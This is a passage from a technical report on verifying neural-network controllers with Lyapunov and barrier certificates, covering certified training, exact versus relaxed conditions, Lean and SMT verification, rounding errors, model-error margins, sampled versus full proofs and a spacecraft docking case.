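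| ReLU network, positivity built in | 25 / 112 | 9.4 | 7.4 / 8.6 | 7.2 |

Built-in positivity alone did not help the ordinary ReLU network, which needed more rounds and certified less than when the verifier had to check positivity. This is probably because the network does not affect V where the cut-off applies, so training gets no signal there. The PLNet has no cut-off, and its upper and lower bounds keep V close to a bowl shape.

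The bounds also control the shape of the certified region. With a ratio ν/μ of 4, the edge of a sublevel set can be at most four times as far from the origin in one direction as in another. Long, thin sets reach the side of the square early, so rounder ones usually cover more of it. In single runs on the pendulum, the expanded area was 1,511 with a ratio of 2 and 232 with a ratio of 32. Ledesma Martin and Pauli caution that training may fail if the bounds are too tight.

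Training and verification together took 259 seconds on average for the PLNet on the pendulum and 156 seconds on the path. The expansion, which is almost entirely verification, accounted for 137 and 22 of those seconds. The quadratic took 159 seconds on the pendulum and 73 on the path, where its expanded region was also more than twice as large as that of the PLNet, the more flexible certificate.

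### Training on verified bounds

Loose bounds make even valid candidates hard to verify, so certified training uses the bounds themselves as the training loss.

The three-ReLU controller shows the difference. Let a be the height of its spike, so u(x) = −x + a·hat(x). A loss computed on the grid with spacing 0.01 does not depend on a. On the box [0.600, 0.610], linear bounds with α = ½ give

u(x) ≤ 5a − x ≤ 5a − 0.6.

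If the loss penalises positive values of this bound, gradient descent lowers the spike, although no sample has hit it. The descent continues until a reaches 0.12, even though V = x² is valid for any a below 0.605. Splitting the box in the middle removes this excess, because both halves pass as soon as a is below 0.605.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, train in this way on discrete-time systems. Their training data are boxes that cover the whole region. After each pass through the data, the program halves every box it could not verify, along the direction that reduces the loss most. If later training causes a verified box to fail, the program splits that box too. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

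The combined condition is easiest to satisfy when V exceeds the level ρ almost everywhere, because little is left to prove, but the certified region is then almost empty. An additional loss term therefore penalises high values of V when too few random states lie in that region.

At the end of training, at least 94% of the boxes passed without further splitting. α,β-CROWN then verified the finished network, splitting boxes further where necessary, and this run provides the proof. Shi and colleagues compared their method with Yang and colleagues' counterexample loop, which trains on violations found by gradient search. For the systems with a state estimator, the state variables include the estimation errors.

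| System | State variables | Loop: training, verification | Loop: certified volume | Bounds: training, verification | Bounds: certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 min, 33 s | 239 | 1.7 min, 1.8 s | 505 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 12.4 min, 39 s | 18.3 | 3.3 min, 3.0 s | 20.8 |
| Pendulum with estimator | 4 | 7.3 min, 94 s | 6.3 | 11.8 min, 5.3 s | 12.2 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.1 min, 1.1 h | 3.3 | 1.5 h, 49 s | 54.4 |
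| Quadrotor with estimator | 8 | 7.5 min, 8.9 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 h, 0.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

For the six-variable quadrotor, certified training moved work from verification to training, and the total time rose from 1.24 to 1.51 hours. For the largest system, the total fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours, but only when the verifier started from the boxes left over from training. When it started from the whole region, it had not finished after 12 hours.

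The certified volume of the largest system grew by a factor of 164, which in eight dimensions makes the region about 1.9 times as wide. It still fills only about 0.1% of the box that Shi and colleagues set out to cover. Some of the growth may come from differences in the loss terms the two methods use to enlarge the region. The comparison includes time and volume but not how quickly the controllers settle or how much control effort they use, so it doesn't show whether certified training makes the controllers worse.

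Kong and colleagues likewise report that, for systems with random disturbances, verifying a certificate trained on bounds requires checking far fewer boxes than verifying one trained ordinarily.

### Smaller and smoother networks

Engineers can also choose networks that give tighter bounds. Yang and colleagues penalise the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which indirectly lowers the network's Lipschitz constant. Shi and colleagues use controllers with only eight units per hidden layer in their experiments. For the systems with six or eight state variables, their V is a quadratic function rather than a neural network.

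A shallower V can certify nearly as large a region as a deeper one. Wei and colleagues (2026) certified a region covering 71.9% of the pendulum's state space with a two-layer V and 75.2% with a four-layer one. For a unicycle following a path, the figures were 62.1% and 63.9%. On the cart with a pole, the two extra layers made verifying the decrease condition six times slower. These networks all have built-in Lipschitz bounds, so the comparison does not show how much an unrestricted network could certify.

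Lowering the Lipschitz bound of V also appears to shorten verification. Halving the bound for the eight-variable robot arm cut the time to verify the decrease condition from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. But V and V/2 have the same sublevel sets and certify the same stability, so a network can meet a smaller Lipschitz bound just by scaling down its output. Wei and colleagues point out that, with a fixed tolerance, the check then becomes less precise relative to V. A very flat V is also harder to train.

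Shrinking a controller's output in this way changes the closed loop. Near the upright position, gravity pulls Wei and colleagues' pendulum over with a torque of 9.81 times the angle. The controller has to apply a larger torque in the opposite direction, so no controller with a Lipschitz constant below 9.81 can stabilise the pendulum, even if it would be easy to verify.

In simulations that started at the edge of the certified region, their controller took 9.7 seconds to settle on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for one trained by Chang and colleagues' method, but it used about 15% less control effort. The two methods differ in more than smoothness, so the slower settling may have other causes.

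## What "verified" covers

A learner-verifier loop ends when the verifier accepts a candidate. What this establishes depends on the exact statement the verifier checked, the arithmetic it used, and how well the equations describe the machine.

### Exact and relaxed conditions

A stability theorem requires the decrease condition at every state except the equilibrium, but verifiers often check something easier. Engineers leave out a ball around the equilibrium, replace sines with polynomials, or allow a small numerical tolerance. Cao and colleagues measured how much published results depend on such changes. They built DynaCertBench, a benchmark that states every problem with exact conditions, alongside LLM2Cert, their system in which a language model proposes certificates. For dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, for example, the first version of Fossil had proved the conditions only at distances between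 0.01 and 1 from the equilibrium. The benchmark requires a proof on the whole disc of radius 1.

The new benchmark started from 233 problems in 15 papers and an earlier benchmark. Many were near-duplicates. Others looked harder than they were, because the controller cancelled the nonlinear terms or the additional variables did not interact with the rest. The new benchmark keeps 80 of these problems, including only 7 of the 29 with five or more state variables, and adds 25 new problems. The total is 105: 26 on stability, 12 on regions of attraction, 13 on sets that trajectories cannot leave, and 54 on safety.

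Five earlier tools could between them handle 51 of these problems, and they verified 19 under their own conditions. Cao and colleagues rechecked the certificates for those 19 under exact conditions, and 11 passed.

In four of the eight failures, three from Fossil 2.0 and one from a tool based on reinforcement learning, dReal returned delta-sat, probably because the checked region included the equilibrium. The reinforcement-learning tool normally excludes a ball of radius 0.05 around it, and the Lyapunov example published with Fossil 2.0 excludes one of radius 0.01. With the equilibrium included, dReal cannot confirm even a valid Lyapunov function, so these certificates may well be correct. The other four failures came from SynNLF, which searches for sum-of-squares proofs with a floating-point solver. SynNLF's theorem requires a positive slack, while its released checking program uses an offset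 of 0.0005 in the decrease condition. These certificates failed when Cao and colleagues removed such allowances.

Cao and colleagues treat delta-sat answers and indefinite sum-of-squares results as inconclusive, so a certificate that fails their recheck lacks a proof but is not necessarily false. The recheck used each tool's own type of verifier, and Lean might have proved some of the eight certificates that did not pass. All four certificates from a tool that uses linear bounds passed, but these were barrier functions, whose conditions do not have to vanish at an equilibrium.

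An exact condition can still be weaker than it looks. In the benchmark's safety problems, a trajectory counts as unsafe only if it reaches the unsafe set without first leaving the domain. Cao and colleagues also assume that every starting state has exactly one trajectory, which continues forever. In one problem they took from a 2022 paper, the published controller did not hold the system at its supposed equilibrium, so they had to change the task.

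### A condition that the solvers could not settle

LLM2Cert starts with a formula from the language model for the certificate and, if necessary, the controller. The program turns the formula into a list of conditions and tests them at up to 1,500 starting states, 1,500 unsafe states, and 2,000 states in the region or on its boundary. If a test fails, the violating states go back to the language model. If all tests pass, each condition goes either to SMT solvers, with a 30-second limit, or to Lean. Conditions on which the solvers time out or return delta-sat also go to Lean.

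A language model writes the Lean proof. The program fixes the theorem in advance so that the model cannot weaken it. It rejects any proof that contains placeholders or additional axioms. The model gets up to six attempts within 900 seconds.

The barrier function h = 1 − x₁² − x₂² from the start of this report went through this process. Its system is

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁,
dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂,

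with the controller u₁ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₂ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²). The solvers quickly proved that the commands stay within their limits and that h has the right sign on the starting and unsafe sets. They could not prove that h increases everywhere on the unit circle. Z3 and Yices do not support the cosine, dReal needs bounded variables and the domain is the whole plane, and cvc5 timed out.

Lean accepted the third proof attempt. On the unit circle,

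dh/dt = 2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (−1.4 + 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

The first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1, because neither square exceeds 1. The third term is at least −0.7, because |x₁x₂| is at most ½. The last term cannot be negative. So dh/dt is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

LLM2Cert verified 81 of the 105 problems. A single proposal without feedback was enough for 63. With feedback, the system verified 57 using only SMT solvers and 60 using only Lean. On the 51 problems that earlier tools could handle, LLM2Cert verified 40, but it missed two that one of those tools had verified under that tool's own conditions.

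### Solvers alone, Lean alone and both

Cao and colleagues compared the verifiers directly by freezing the 81 verified certificates and running each method on the same 296 conditions. Each method's time is an average over the certificates it verified.

| | SMT alone | Lean alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial systems (41) | 41 verified, 1.7 s | 30 verified, 512 s | 41 verified, 2.5 s |
| Other systems (40) | 18 verified, 8.3 s | 34 verified, 638 s | 40 verified, 239 s |
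| All (81) | 59 verified, 3.7 s | 64 verified, 579 s | 81 verified, 119 s |

The last column shows 81 because the test included only certificates that the combined system had already verified. Separate runs give a fairer comparison. Solvers alone verified 59 certificates, and Lean alone verified 21 of the other 22. All 21 are for non-polynomial systems. Raising the solver time limit from 30 to 900 seconds per condition added only one certificate.

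The language model repaired more failed Lean proofs when it received more information about the failure. Of the same 26 failed first attempts, it repaired one when told only that the proof had failed, 17 when given the compiler's messages, and 21 when the program also sorted the errors and looked up relevant lemmas.

In the combined run, solvers settled 253 of the 296 conditions, and Lean settled the other 43. Lean handled none of the conditions for polynomial systems, so the certificates for those systems depend on the solvers' code being correct. Lean did check the theorems showing that such conditions imply stability or safety.

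### Rounding errors

A verifier can check the exact statement and still accept a false one because of rounding. Double-precision numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so a computer that adds 0.5 to 10¹⁷ gets 10¹⁷ again. Take dx/dt = u(x) between −1 and 1 with the controller

u(x) = −x + 2[ReLU(x + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷].

In exact arithmetic, the bracket equals x, so u(x) = x and every nonzero state moves away from the equilibrium. In double precision, the bracket evaluates to zero, so a verifier that ignores rounding computes u(x) = −x and accepts V = x² as a Lyapunov function.

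This controller works if the machine's computer makes the same rounding error, but the opposite case is more dangerous. For u(x) = x − 2[ReLU(x + 10¹⁷) − 10¹⁷], a verifier with perfect arithmetic correctly proves that u(x) = −x and that the system is stable. But rounding makes the machine compute u(x) = x, which drives the state away from zero. A proof about real numbers covers the program on the machine only if someone also bounds that program's rounding errors.

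Researchers have exploited such errors in image classifiers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Jia and Rinard found misclassified images in regions where a verifier had ruled them out. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and coworkers built networks with very large weights, and a supposedly complete verifier missed their misbehaviour.

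Trained controllers rarely have weights like these. In the three-ReLU controller, large terms have to cancel to the right of the spike, and single-precision rounding changes u by less than 0.0002. Since u is at most −0.606 there, rounding cannot change its sign. Rounding matters mainly where the margin is close to zero, as it is near the equilibrium, or where someone has chosen the weights to exploit it.

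Numerical sum-of-squares solvers have a related weakness. To prove that a polynomial p is never negative, a program looks for a symmetric matrix Q such that p(x) = m(x)ᵀQm(x), where m(x) is a list of monomials such as 1, x and x². If Q has no negative eigenvalues, p is a sum of squares. *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes how this search becomes a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that numerical solvers solve only to within a tolerance.

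The tolerance can cause a solver to accept a false claim. The polynomial x² − 2x + 0.9999999 equals −10⁻⁷ at x = 1, so it is not a sum of squares. With m = (1, x), the only possible Q has rows (0.9999999, −1) and (−1, 1), and its smaller eigenvalue is about −5 × 10⁻⁸. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ treats that eigenvalue as zero and accepts the polynomial as a sum of squares.

### Exact fractions and proof assistants

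Outward rounding, which dReal uses, prevents false acceptance in interval calculations. For the first controller above and x between 0.5 and 0.6, it gives bounds of 0 and 16 for the bracket and −0.6 and 31.5 for u. These bounds do not prove that u is negative, so the verifier does not accept the false certificate.

For sums of squares, a program can replace the solver's approximate matrix with exact fractions. Suppose the solver returns entries such as 0.99999998 for the polynomial 2x² − 2x + 1. Rounding gives a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), which corresponds to (1 − x)² + x². Multiplying this out gives the original polynomial. Rounding works here because the matrix's smallest eigenvalue, 0.38, is far larger than the rounding error. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 project that checks exact sum-of-squares Lyapunov certificates in the proof assistant Minlog.

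*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) applies the same idea to networks. On each linear piece of a ReLU network, a counterexample would have to satisfy linear inequalities Av ≤ b, where v contains the input and the values inside the network. Suppose a solver supplies nonnegative multipliers y with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. Multiplying the inequalities by y and adding them gives 0 ≤ yᵀb, a contradiction, so the piece contains no counterexample. Farkas's lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the inequalities have no solution.

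For example, to the right of the spike in the three-ReLU controller, multiplying the equations for the three units by 705, −1,410 and 705 and adding them reproduces the cancellation that leaves u = −x. (An equation counts as two inequalities, so its multiplier can have either sign.) Together with x ≥ 0.606, this rules out u ≥ 0. A checker only has to multiply and add fractions, so the multipliers can come from a solver that uses floating-point arithmetic.

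Gokavarapu proves that a list of inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. A complete proof still requires multipliers for every piece that the verifier discarded, and a check that the pieces cover the region. The fractions must also match the weights stored in the network. Binary cannot represent 0.604 exactly, so a proof about the stored network must use the nearby fraction stored in its place. As with mixed-integer encodings, a pendulum's sine needs separate bounds.

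A proof assistant can check these calculations together with the theorem that establishes what they prove. TorchLean (George, Cruden and coworkers, 2026) formalises neural networks in Lean. Cao and colleagues count it among recent projects that define in Lean what a network computes and check bounds for learned controllers. Such a definition must specify whether the network is a function of real numbers or a floating-point program. For the two controllers with the weight 10¹⁷, whether the system is stable depends on that choice.

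### A proof about a humanoid robot's sense of vertical

A walking robot must know which way is up to notice that it is falling. In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) examine a tilt estimator that combines an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a velocity measurement. They derived equations for the estimation error from a physical model and proved in Rocq that every physically meaningful error converges to one of two equilibria. The estimate is correct at one equilibrium and points in exactly the opposite direction at the other, as if the robot were upside down.

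The estimator first computes an intermediate estimate, whose error decays exponentially. Once that error is gone, the angle θ between the estimated and the true vertical obeys

dθ/dt = −γ sin θ,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. With V = 1 − cos θ, dV/dt = −γ sin²θ. This is negative except at 0 and 180 degrees, so V also stops falling at the wrong equilibrium, and the ordinary decrease condition fails. Affeldt and colleagues instead used LaSalle's invariance principle, which shows where trajectories can end up when V never rises but may stop falling.

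The wrong equilibrium is unstable. An estimate that starts 179 degrees off comes within 1 degree of the true tilt after a time of about 9.5/γ. The estimator's designers wanted to show that the estimate converges to the true tilt from almost every starting error. The Rocq theorem covers only the first part of that argument and does not establish which equilibrium the error reaches.

Rocq users must also prove facts that engineers usually take for granted. Affeldt and colleagues had to formalise the theorem that a differential equation with a Lipschitz right-hand side has exactly one solution from each starting state. An earlier Rocq proof about an inverted pendulum relied on axioms for differential equations.

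The proof assumes perfect measurements. Affeldt and colleagues name sensor calibration and software correctness as separate requirements. *Lyapunov-Stable Orientation Estimator for Humanoid Robots* (2020) describes a C++ library that implements an estimator of this type. The researchers tested it on two full-size humanoids but did not know the robots' true orientation, so they judged the estimator by its stability in two experiments. The Rocq theorem is about a differential equation and does not cover the library's time steps or rounding.

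### From the equations to the machine

No model is exact. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantees of barrier functions carry over to real robots only if the model is very accurate, and that a payload or wind can change a drone's behaviour considerably.

A certificate can tolerate some error if its inequalities hold with a margin. Suppose the machine obeys dx/dt = f(x) + e, where e contains everything that the model leaves out and is never longer than E. If a verifier has proved that V falls at a rate of at least m(x) in the model, then on the machine

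dV/dt = ∇V(x)·f(x) + ∇V(x)·e ≤ −m(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖·E.

V therefore still falls at every state where m(x) is greater than ‖∇V(x)‖·E.

For f(x) = −x and V = x², m(x) = 2x² and ‖∇V(x)‖ = 2|x|, so V falls wherever |x| is greater than E. The state ends up within E of zero but may never reach zero. For example, a constant error of 0.05 moves the resting point to 0.05. If the error is at most k|x| for some k below 1, V falls at every state except zero, so the state still converges to zero. Wei and colleagues use this kind of state-dependent bound for the certificates they published in 2026.

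The barrier function that Lean verified has a margin too. On the unit circle, dh/dt is at least 0.3 and the gradient of h has length 2, so h still increases there if the velocity is wrong by less than 0.15. This margin has to cover every difference between the model and the machine, including those in the controller.

The proof assumes that the controller reacts continuously to the exact state. A digital controller measures the state, computes a command and holds it until the next update. Inside the unit disc the state moves at a speed of less than 2, and the commands change by no more than the distance it has moved. If the measurement behind the current command is a time T old, the command is therefore off by at most 2T. An error of size s in the measured state adds at most s. The state stays in the disc if

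2T + s + (remaining model error) < 0.15.

For a controller that updates every 0.01 time units with a delay of 0.02, T is at most 0.03, which uses up 0.06 of the margin. An estimation error of 0.05 then leaves 0.04 for wind and other effects. The Lean proof provides the margin, but the engineer has to justify the numbers for the delay, the sensors and the wind separately.

The more strongly a controller reacts, the less time it can safely hold a command between updates. The continuous-time system dx/dt = −10x is stable. But if a digital controller measures x and holds the command −10x for 0.3 time units, each update turns x into −2x, and the state diverges. Verifying the discrete-time closed loop directly is safer for such systems. An engineer can account for a delay by adding recent commands to the state, and for estimation errors by adding those errors, as Yang and colleagues did, but each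 addition raises the state's dimension.

Estimation errors are hardest to describe when the controller relies on a camera. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2026) addresses this kind of perceptual uncertainty using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which computes the states from which the worst possible disturbance could force a system to fail.

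### Certificates trained to tolerate errors

An engineer can also train the certificate to have a larger margin. Wang, Wu and Singh (2026) do this in *Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* for discrete-time systems that must reach a goal region without entering an unsafe one. Their certificate V starts at or below a level β and is at least a higher level α in the unsafe region. At each step before the goal, V must fall by at least ε wherever the next state lands within a distance δ of the predicted one. The state then cannot become unsafe, since V would have to rise. It must also reach the goal, because V has a lower limit and cannot fall by ε forever.

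Suppose V falls by at least ε_r at each step of the exact model and has Lipschitz constant L. If the actual next state is within δ of the predicted one, V is at most Lδ higher than predicted, so it still falls by at least ε_r − Lδ. The certificate therefore holds for any error smaller than ε_r/L. With ε_r = 0.05 and L = 2, the actual state can differ from the prediction by almost 0.025 at every step. Scaling V down does not raise this limit, because it shrinks ε_r and L by the same factor.

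Wang and colleagues compare three ways to train for this property. The first searches near the predicted state for the point where V is highest and requires a decrease even there, but the search may miss the worst point. The second adds Lδ to the decrease required at each training state. The third penalises a large L. Wang and colleagues estimate L by multiplying the layers' stretching factors. This usually overestimates L, so the true tolerance is probably larger than the certified one.

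On an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task, training for robustness increased the certified tolerance by a factor of up to 4.6 over ordinary training. It also increased the success rate in trials under strong perturbations by a factor of up to 2.4. The certified tolerance is useful only if the machine's errors stay below it, but trials on the machine only measure those errors at finitely many states.

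Some requirements concern performance as well as stability. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained controllers together with certificates of dissipativity. Such a certificate is a kind of stored energy whose rate of growth is bounded by a chosen function of the disturbance and the output. One choice of this function limits how strongly a disturbance can affect the output. They trained on counterexamples, verified the result with α,β-CROWN, and certified regions up to 78 times larger than those from a method based on linear matrix inequalities.

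If the error changes over time, a fixed bound has to cover the worst case at all times. Pan and colleagues instead update a learned model of the disturbance during operation and use conformal prediction to estimate the model's uncertainty. Their controller is cautious at first and becomes less so as data arrive, but the guarantee holds only with a stated probability and requires assumptions about how smoothly the model and the trajectory change.

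### Models learned from data

Some projects derive the system's equations from samples. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) assumes that the true dynamics have the form dx/dt = A·Z(x, u), where the engineer knows the library of functions Z(x, u) but not the matrix A. The engineer records the state, the command and the velocity at several moments. If the recordings are exact and varied enough, the engineer can solve for A exactly with linear algebra. A finite number of samples is then enough to describe the system at every state, because A is the only unknown in the assumed form.

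In one example, they added a command to the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system with three state variables. The library has six functions and the recording has 300 samples. They trained a controller and a neural V, each with one hidden layer of 80 tanh units, and used dReal to prove the conditions on the box from −1 to 1 along each axis, except in a ball of radius 0.1. In a second example, the controller keeps an iron ball suspended 7 mm from an electromagnet. This example used 50 samples, and the region excluded from the proof was a ball of radius 0.04 in scaled coordinates.

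Noise in the recorded velocities makes A uncertain. The identified model predicts the velocity at a state x as a weighted sum of the recorded velocities. The weights, w(x), depend on the library and the recording, and noise enters the prediction with the same weights. Let p(x) be the rate of change of V in the identified model, and let the matrix Δ bound the total noise in the recording. V then falls in every system consistent with the data if

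p(x) + ‖Δᵀ∇V(x)‖·‖w(x)‖ < 0.

Hu and colleagues give the solver a slightly stricter inequality that avoids the product of two lengths. As with a bounded model error, the decrease under the model must exceed the largest possible effect of the error.

More data do not always reduce this uncertainty. If each measurement can be wrong by a fixed amount, the sensor could be wrong in the same direction every time, and repeating the experiment would not reveal the error.

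The proof also relies on sampling near the equilibrium. Inside the excluded ball, Hu and colleagues use a quadratic Lyapunov function, which requires an upper limit on the second derivatives of the closed loop. They use the largest value found among dense samples, although the true maximum may be higher. They also apply this limit in a larger ball than the one they sampled. For the Lorenz system, the calculation would allow an excluded ball of radius 0.83, far larger than the 0.1 they use. For the suspended-ball system, it allows 0.062 and they use 0.04, so second derivatives 55% higher would invalidate the argument. In the terms used here, this part of the certificate is numerically valid but not formally proven. Interval bounds on the second derivatives over the larger ball could complete the proof.

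A library that lacks a needed function can lead to a correct proof about the wrong system. Suppose the machine obeys dx/dt = −x + x³ but the library contains only x. If the samples are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, the best fit is dx/dt = −0.85x, which differs from the true velocity by at most 0.05 in that range. An engineer might mistake this difference for noise. V = x² proves that the fitted system converges from every starting state, but the machine diverges if it starts at |x| > 1.

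If no library is available, an engineer can train a neural network to predict the velocity. Within a distance r of a sample, the network's error is at most its error at the sample plus (L_f + L_N)r, where L_f and L_N are the Lipschitz constants of the machine's dynamics and of the network. The engineer can get L_N from the network's weights but needs physical knowledge of the machine to get L_f. Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that combines such error bounds with SMT solvers.

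## What samples and proofs cost in safety-critical practice

An engineer with a deadline cannot run every check on every design, so someone has to decide how much certainty is worth the effort. In February 2026, Kong and colleagues obtained both full proofs and sampled guarantees for the same systems, which made it possible to compare the effort each requires.

### One task, two guarantees

The systems face random disturbances and must reach a goal region without first entering an unsafe one. The certificate V is nonnegative, at most 1 at every starting state, and at least β at every unsafe state. At all other states outside the goal, it decreases on average. The expected value of V at the end of a run is therefore at most 1. Since V is at least β when a run ends in an unsafe state, the probability of such an ending is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system reaches the goal safely with probability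 at least 95%.

The first method is certified training. Its loss adds up the worst violation that verified bounds allow on each cell of the domain, so a loss of zero proves that the domain contains no violations. The program periodically splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

The second method trains V on samples, then freezes every layer except the last and refits that layer. Because V and its average rate of change are linear in the last layer's weights, a linear program can find the largest β for which all conditions hold at N random states. The scenario theorem then bounds the probability ε that a new state violates any of these conditions. Random sampling found violations in every pre-trained certificate, and the refit removes them.

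The table gives average times over five runs. The linear systems share one structure, with disturbances that grow in proportion to the state. The sampled guarantees hold with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹.

| System | State variables | Full proof: time, cells | 100,000 samples: time, ε | 1 million samples: time, ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 423 s, 9,227 | 2.7 s, 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 30 s, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
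| Linear | 2 | 14 s, 607 | 9.5 s, 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 92 s, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Linear | 3 | 640 s, 7,319 | 9.4 s, 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 93 s, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Linear | 4 | 4,241 s, 61,228 | 2.8 s, 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 s, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Linear | 5 | 114,282 s, 342,208 | 2.8 s, 5.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 31 s, 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Linear | 10 | not attempted | 9.5 s, 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 94 s, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |

With five state variables, the proof took 32 hours and the sampled guarantee took 3 seconds. The hardware differed, but the sampling method ran on a single thread of a desktop processor, so its hardware probably gave it no advantage. The sampling times may exclude the initial training, since they depend on the number of samples and the width of the last layer but hardly at all on the number of state variables. That width also explains why ε is smaller for five variables than for three, since the last layer had 16 inputs with five variables and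 64 with three.

Proof is sometimes faster than sampling. For the linear system with two variables, the proof took 14 seconds, while the guarantee from a million samples took 92 seconds. With ten variables, only sampling produced a result.

### What another hour buys

Ten times as many samples make ε ten times smaller. The five-variable proof took 32 hours, which would be enough time for about 4 billion samples if the linear program could handle that many. That would reduce ε to roughly 10⁻⁸.

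Even a small ε can allow violations across a wide region, because ε is a probability under the sampling distribution. Kong and colleagues drew 10% of their samples from each of the starting, goal and unsafe regions, and 70% from everywhere else. With 100,000 samples, violations could therefore fill 0.56% of the starting region or 0.08% of the remaining space. In a five-dimensional domain 200 units wide, a cube with 0.08% of the volume is 48 units wide. With 4 billion samples, the cube could still be about 6 units wide.

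The sampled certificate for this system has a β that corresponds to a 99.9% chance of success. That figure is valid only if the conditions on V also hold in the region where ε allows them to fail. If they fail there, V gives no bound on the chance of success, however small ε is.

The full proof removes this reservation, but it proves only that the chance of success is at least 95%. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and certificate together for NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which must move from near-hover to forward flight. The proof took 23 hours for a model with three state variables. Every simulated run succeeded, but the proof does not rule out a failure in one transition in 20, and an aviation authority would need a far larger β.

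An unfinished proof can also be useful. In *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025) train on samples and then use branch and bound to prove that V falls on average. If their program reaches its splitting limit with cells still unresolved, it reports failure.

The proof still holds for the cells that passed, however. Suppose the verifier has already proved the other conditions, and V is at least 10 on every open cell. Then V falls on average wherever it is below 10 outside the goal, and the argument that gave 95% now gives 90%. If V could be as low as 1 on an open cell, the unfinished proof gives no guarantee. For a Lyapunov function, the engineer can likewise lower the level c until the sublevel set contains no open boxes except those around the equilibrium.

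The time required depends on more than dimension. Including training, Yarbrough and colleagues needed 77 seconds for their epidemic model, which has ten state variables, and 3,194 seconds for the robot arm, which has four.

### Checks in order of cost

An engineer can arrange the methods in five stages so that quick checks can reject bad candidates before slower checks begin. Each stage needs a rule for when to stop.

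1. **Random samples.** Choose ε and the confidence in advance, and draw the required number of fresh states. Stop at the first violation and retrain. If every state passes, go on to the next stage.
2. **Gradient search.** Start from random states and from the samples that passed by the smallest margins, preferably with a different search method from the one used in training. Stop at the first violation or after a fixed number of starts.
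3. **Fast bounds.** Make one pass over a coarse set of boxes. A box that passes needs no further attention unless V or the controller changes.
4. **Full proof.** Apply branch and bound or a solver to the remaining boxes. Stop when none remain, when a counterexample appears, or when the time runs out. Stop early if the same tiny boxes stay open after many splits, since a real violation or an inequality that is exactly zero would have this effect. After a timeout, work out what the unfinished proof already covers.
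5. **Independent check.** Recheck the proof with a separate program, in exact arithmetic or in a proof assistant. Stop when it accepts. If it rejects the proof, examine the proof before discarding V, which may still be valid.

Any retraining sends the candidate back to the first stage with new samples.

The later stages can find violations that the first two miss. In the three-ReLU controller, 138,000 random samples can miss a spike one tenth as wide as the original, and a gradient search with steps of 0.0001 can skip over it. Branch and bound that tests the midpoint of each open box must find the violation within 17 rounds of halving.

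### Spacecraft docking

Docking became a test case for these methods because mistakes have serious consequences and the equations of motion are simple. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a 12-kilogram spacecraft that approaches another in two dimensions, so its state has two position and two velocity components. The spacecraft must reach a small square around the target without exceeding a speed limit that rises slightly with distance from the target.

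Before a proof was attempted, seven controller sizes were simulated from 4,000 random starts each. A network with two layers of 64 units docked and obeyed the speed limit in 100% of runs, while one with two layers of 32 units obeyed it in 5%. If the larger network had no failures at all, the zero-failure bound limits its failure probability to about 0.4% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, after allowing for the choice among seven networks.

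The controller used for the proof had two layers of only 20 units, because the aim was to find the smallest networks for which the learner-verifier loop would finish in reasonable time. The certificate V had two layers of 30 units. Its value had to start at or below 1, stay below its value in the unsafe region, and fall by at least 10⁻⁷ at each step until the spacecraft docked.

A standard certificate succeeded in only one of 25 trials, and only for starting positions within 1 metre of the target in each direction. Mandal and colleagues then fixed V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 in the unsafe region, so the network had to learn only the values in between. With this change, two of five trials succeeded at 3 metres within the 12-hour limit, but all five failed at 4 metres.

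Chaining certificates extended the proof to more distant starts. Once one controller has a proof for starts within 3 metres, the next only has to bring the spacecraft from 5 metres into the region where the first is certain to succeed. Five such stages covered starts within 11 metres and took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest of five trials at each stage. Using the average time for the final stage instead would bring the total to 7.7 hours.

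The proven limit on the time to reach the goal is much longer than the times seen in simulation. If V never drops below −10, a decrease of 10⁻⁷ per step allows one controller up to 110 million steps to reach its goal. Simulated networks of similar size docked in 50 to 60 steps on average. The 10⁻⁷ decrease is also no larger than the spacing of single-precision numbers just above 1, so rounding errors need to be considered.

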